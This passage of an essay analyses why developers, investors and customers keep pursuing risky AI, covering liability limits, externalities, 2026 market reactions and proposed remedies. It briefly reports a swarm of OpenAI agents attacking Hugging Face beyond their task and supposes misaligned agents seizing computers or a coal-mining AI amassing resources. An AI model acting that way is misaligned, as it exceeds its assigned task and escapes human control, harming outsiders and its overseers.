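| The developer stops | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If one developer stops and the rival goes ahead, the one who stops gives up half a career and humanity faces the same risk. So the developer does better to go ahead too. Both would prefer that both stopped, but if each expects the other to continue, neither will stop.

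The table's figures apply only if a second dangerous model adds nothing to the risk. If each company's model added its own one per cent risk, the developer would lose the equivalent of two careers by going ahead alongside the rival and 1.5 by stopping, so it should stop regardless of what the rival does. "Somebody else will do it" is therefore a good excuse only if refusing would hardly change the total risk. It's probably a better excuse for one of a hundred million customers than for one of the five or so companies that can build the most capable models.

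### A firm can lose only what it has

Company law also shields developers from paying for some of the harm they might do. Under limited liability, shareholders normally lose no more than they paid for their shares, and a company that can't pay its debts goes bankrupt.

Suppose a firm with $200 million in capital is considering a project that would earn it $5 million but has a one per cent chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million, but the firm can lose no more than its $200 million, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. Its victims, or taxpayers, bear the other $8 million. The firm will therefore go ahead, even though the total expected loss exceeds the project's earnings by $5 million.

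The firm will also spend too little on safety. Halving the risk would reduce the total expected loss by $5 million, but the firm would save only $1 million of that. And if the possible loss were $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the firm's own expected loss would still be $2 million.

Large companies are more careful about accidents of moderate size because they have more to lose. Anthropic had $131 billion in hand before it sold shares to the public, so it could easily pay for a $1 billion accident. But its chief executive worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even Anthropic might not be able to pay for that, and nobody would be alive to sue a company that caused human extinction.

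### When would buyers stop?

Grace's argument is much weaker when the danger is immediate and falls on the buyer. If the AI lawyer had a five per cent chance of losing the client's $500,000 house this month, the client would face an expected loss of $25,000 and would gladly pay $10,000 for a human. No concern for humanity is necessary. (This works only if the client can detect the fault.)

Demand is also weaker when someone can trace the harm and charge the seller for it. A seller who had to pay $20,000 for the harm done by each sale would have to charge more than $20,000, and buyers would hire the human lawyer instead. Courts can trace and charge for the loss of a house, but they would struggle to work out how much power each of a million sales took from humanity.

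Grace gives several reasons to expect the harder kind of case. The disaster may come decades after the decisions that caused it. Many people say they don't care about humanity's long-run survival for its own sake. And a system can serve its owner well for years before it does harm. Grace's example is an AI system that mines coal very aggressively. It is useful to a coal company until it controls enough resources to mine on a destructive scale.

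### Adam Smith and the severed finger

The economist James Miller loves markets and has written a textbook on them, but in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* he argues that they are probably leading towards a superintelligence that kills everyone. Borrowing an example from Smith, the 18th-century economist, Miller asks students to imagine seeing news of an earthquake that has killed more than 100,000 people in an unfamiliar country, and then accidentally cutting off the tip of a little finger. The students admit that if they phoned their mothers, they would talk about the finger.

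Smith thought that self-interest usually does more good than harm in a market, because a baker who wants more money has to make better bread. Problems arise with externalities, which are effects on people outside the sale. In Miller's first example, a bakery is noisy, and its neighbours can complain and perhaps accept free loaves as compensation. If the bakery pollutes a whole city's air, it has too many victims to bargain with, but the government can intervene. If it pollutes the whole planet, governments have to cooperate, and politicians may ignore damage that will appear only after they leave office.

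With AI, people also disagree about whether the pollution is harmful at all. Miller thinks AI combines all these difficulties and that trillions of dollars in profit make them worse.

One reader of the essay added that bargaining depends on secure property rights. The bakery's neighbours can make a deal because a court will enforce it, but an AI system that overthrew governments could take everything.

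Miller also argues that an employee who quits an AI company achieves little, since the company will hire somebody nearly as good. Another reader replied that a chief executive has far more influence over how the company spends its money. That is true, so the people at the top can't use Miller's argument as an excuse, though they can still say that a rival would take their company's place.

### Wouldn't the developers die too?

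Some people object that extinction isn't an ordinary externality, because AI developers and their customers would die with everyone else, whereas a chemical company's directors can live upstream of their factory. On this view, developers who were rational and knew all the facts would be careful for their own sake. The objectors see the main problem as ignorance of what widespread use of AI will do over decades, which nobody can predict, so they favour more research into the risks rather than a tax on AI.

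Developers bear some of the risk themselves, but their share is tiny. Suppose everybody would accept a one per cent chance of death for $100,000. A company's 5,000 staff would then accept the risk for a total of $500 million, while the world's eight billion people would require $800 trillion. If the model would earn $100 billion, the staff could all agree to go ahead even if they knew every relevant fact. Poorer people might accept less than $100,000, but the $800 trillion estimate would have to be 8,000 times too high for the project to be worthwhile for the world.

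Fear for their own lives would restrain developers much more if the risk of death were as high as 50 per cent, since few people would accept that for any amount of money. This restraint is less reliable when developers don't know how large the risk is. If ten companies estimate the same risk differently, the most optimistic one will build the model, and it may have underestimated the risk.

### What investors and customers did in 2026

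On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction in the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Amodei had already put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, a phrase that could cover outcomes short of extinction.

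Anthropic repeated the warning in its prospectus, telling prospective investors that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (DMNews, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*, 2026). It also acknowledged that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). Investors then bought a record amount of shares. The price rose 17 per cent on the first day, while American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

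Customers didn't leave either. At the end of October, seven weeks after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's sales were running about a fifth higher than in the third quarter.

OpenAI's customers had seen actual harm that summer, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei writes that the agents went after targets unrelated to their task. The damage was small, and OpenAI's revenue from businesses still doubled in the third quarter. This is what we would expect if Grace's argument is right, since the attack hurt an outsider rather than the firms paying for agents. But those firms may also have thought that their own agents would behave better.

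### Disbelief, distance or competition?

Some people don't believe the warnings. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, calls them "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), though he accepts that AI has many real risks. Others suspect the warnings are a sales technique, since a product that might kill everyone must be powerful, as Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Anthropic does benefit from looking powerful, and a company preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to list every risk it can think of. It's less clear what Coxon gained by leaving ten weeks before the share sale.

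Disbelief in the danger is a poor explanation for the general public's use of AI. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). Some of the 53 per cent may not really believe their answer, since giving it to a pollster has no consequences for them. *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (Wiggins, 2026) suggests that people can accept a risk intellectually without feeling it, because they react mostly to dangers that are vivid and easy to remember.

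A high share price also doesn't show that investors doubt the danger. If an investor were sure there was a 10 per cent chance of extinction, selling Anthropic shares would not make them any safer, and government bonds, houses and other companies' shares would be just as worthless after extinction. The investor might even want more Anthropic shares, because a technology that could kill everyone might earn enormous profits if it didn't. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, calls the prospect of apocalypse "surprisingly bullish".

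The price does reflect the risk of smaller disasters. An accident that bankrupted Anthropic but killed nobody would hurt its shareholders more than other investors. Its shareholders must either think such an accident unlikely or expect profits large enough to justify the risk.

Distance in time explains less of people's tolerance for the risk than Grace expected in 2022. A 10 per cent risk over a decade is about one per cent a year. Most of today's investors and customers expect to be alive in ten years, so they are tolerating a danger to themselves as well as to future generations.

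Competition best explains the companies' behaviour. In September Amodei wrote that the industry must slow its improvement of models. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI agreed within hours. But as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will let in outside evaluators unilaterally and will slow down only if the whole industry does. A developer would take this position if it were willing to stop once its rivals did, but also if it never expected them to stop and wanted credit for offering.

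Amodei has since made a stronger promise. DMNews reports that when he rang Nasdaq's opening bell in November, he said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. The physicist and safety campaigner Max Tegmark accuses the company of racing in private while warning in public. If Anthropic holds back a valuable model while its rivals release theirs, that will be good evidence that competition still leaves companies a choice.

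Amodei also thinks competition can spread safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that after a few of these conversations, other companies become much more interested in the practice, and he compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. This is plausible for practices that recruits can see and that cost little. It would be much harder for recruits to make a rival give up $100 billion in sales, and Amodei accepts that the opposite pressure is "very real".

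Investors, customers and companies seem to have different reasons for continuing despite the warnings. Many investors and customers may doubt the warnings, but even those who believe them would give something up by walking away and would hardly reduce the danger. The companies could reduce it, but they say they are waiting for each other to act.

### How could the danger become part of the price?

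On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI for having "endangered the public", according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). In the case, which has barely begun, the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is a legal claim about harm to the community at large, so it could cover people who never bought anything from OpenAI.

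Even if developers are liable for the harm they cause, courts can't collect more from a firm than it has, and they couldn't punish anyone after human extinction. To make developers take the largest risks into account, courts would have to impose heavy damages for small accidents that could easily have been large ones.

**Compulsory insurance.** Many countries require drivers to have insurance, partly because most drivers couldn't pay for a serious accident. The same rule would fix the problem of the firm with $200 million. If the law required the firm to insure against the full $1 billion loss, its premium would be at least $10 million, so the project that earned $5 million would no longer be worthwhile. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the firm's safety work.

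Insurers would have to be willing to sell the insurance, though. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Insurers are adding exclusions for AI, and no major government seems to require developers to insure against catastrophe. The federal backstop that CSIS proposed would make cover easier to find. But unless the government charged developers for it, taxpayers would bear the risk and the price would again fail to reflect the danger.

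A government can also license AI models, refusing to let a developer build or sell one until it passes safety tests. The developer then pays for the tests and the delay, and earns nothing from a model that fails. The United States has no such system for the most capable models. In September six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026).

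Amodei wants Congress to go further and require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators at each company and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence.

None of this removes the fear that somebody else will go ahead. Miller suggests letting AI companies collude, which competition law normally forbids, so they can slow down together. He admits this could make them dangerously powerful. A reader objected that each company would have a strong incentive to cheat.

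Developers would be more likely to cheat if they cared less about the risk. In the earlier table, the developer who valued the future at 100 careers would keep an agreement as long as the rival did. A developer who valued it at 20 careers would count the one per cent risk as a loss of a fifth of a career, less than the half a career lost by stopping. That developer would cheat even if everyone else kept the agreement, so the agreement would need penalties as well as inspectors. Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, but says some useful forms of coordination would need the government's support to be legal.

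Agreements between states have made the least progress. Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which may help in an emergency but wouldn't limit what either country builds.

One reader reminded Miller that governments knew how dangerous nuclear weapons were and built thousands of them anyway. But governments also kept plutonium off the open market, and the reader thought they could restrict the most advanced AI chips in the same way. Miller found this encouraging. The reader didn't expect it to slow AI development, because governments would take the chips from private companies and build the AI themselves.
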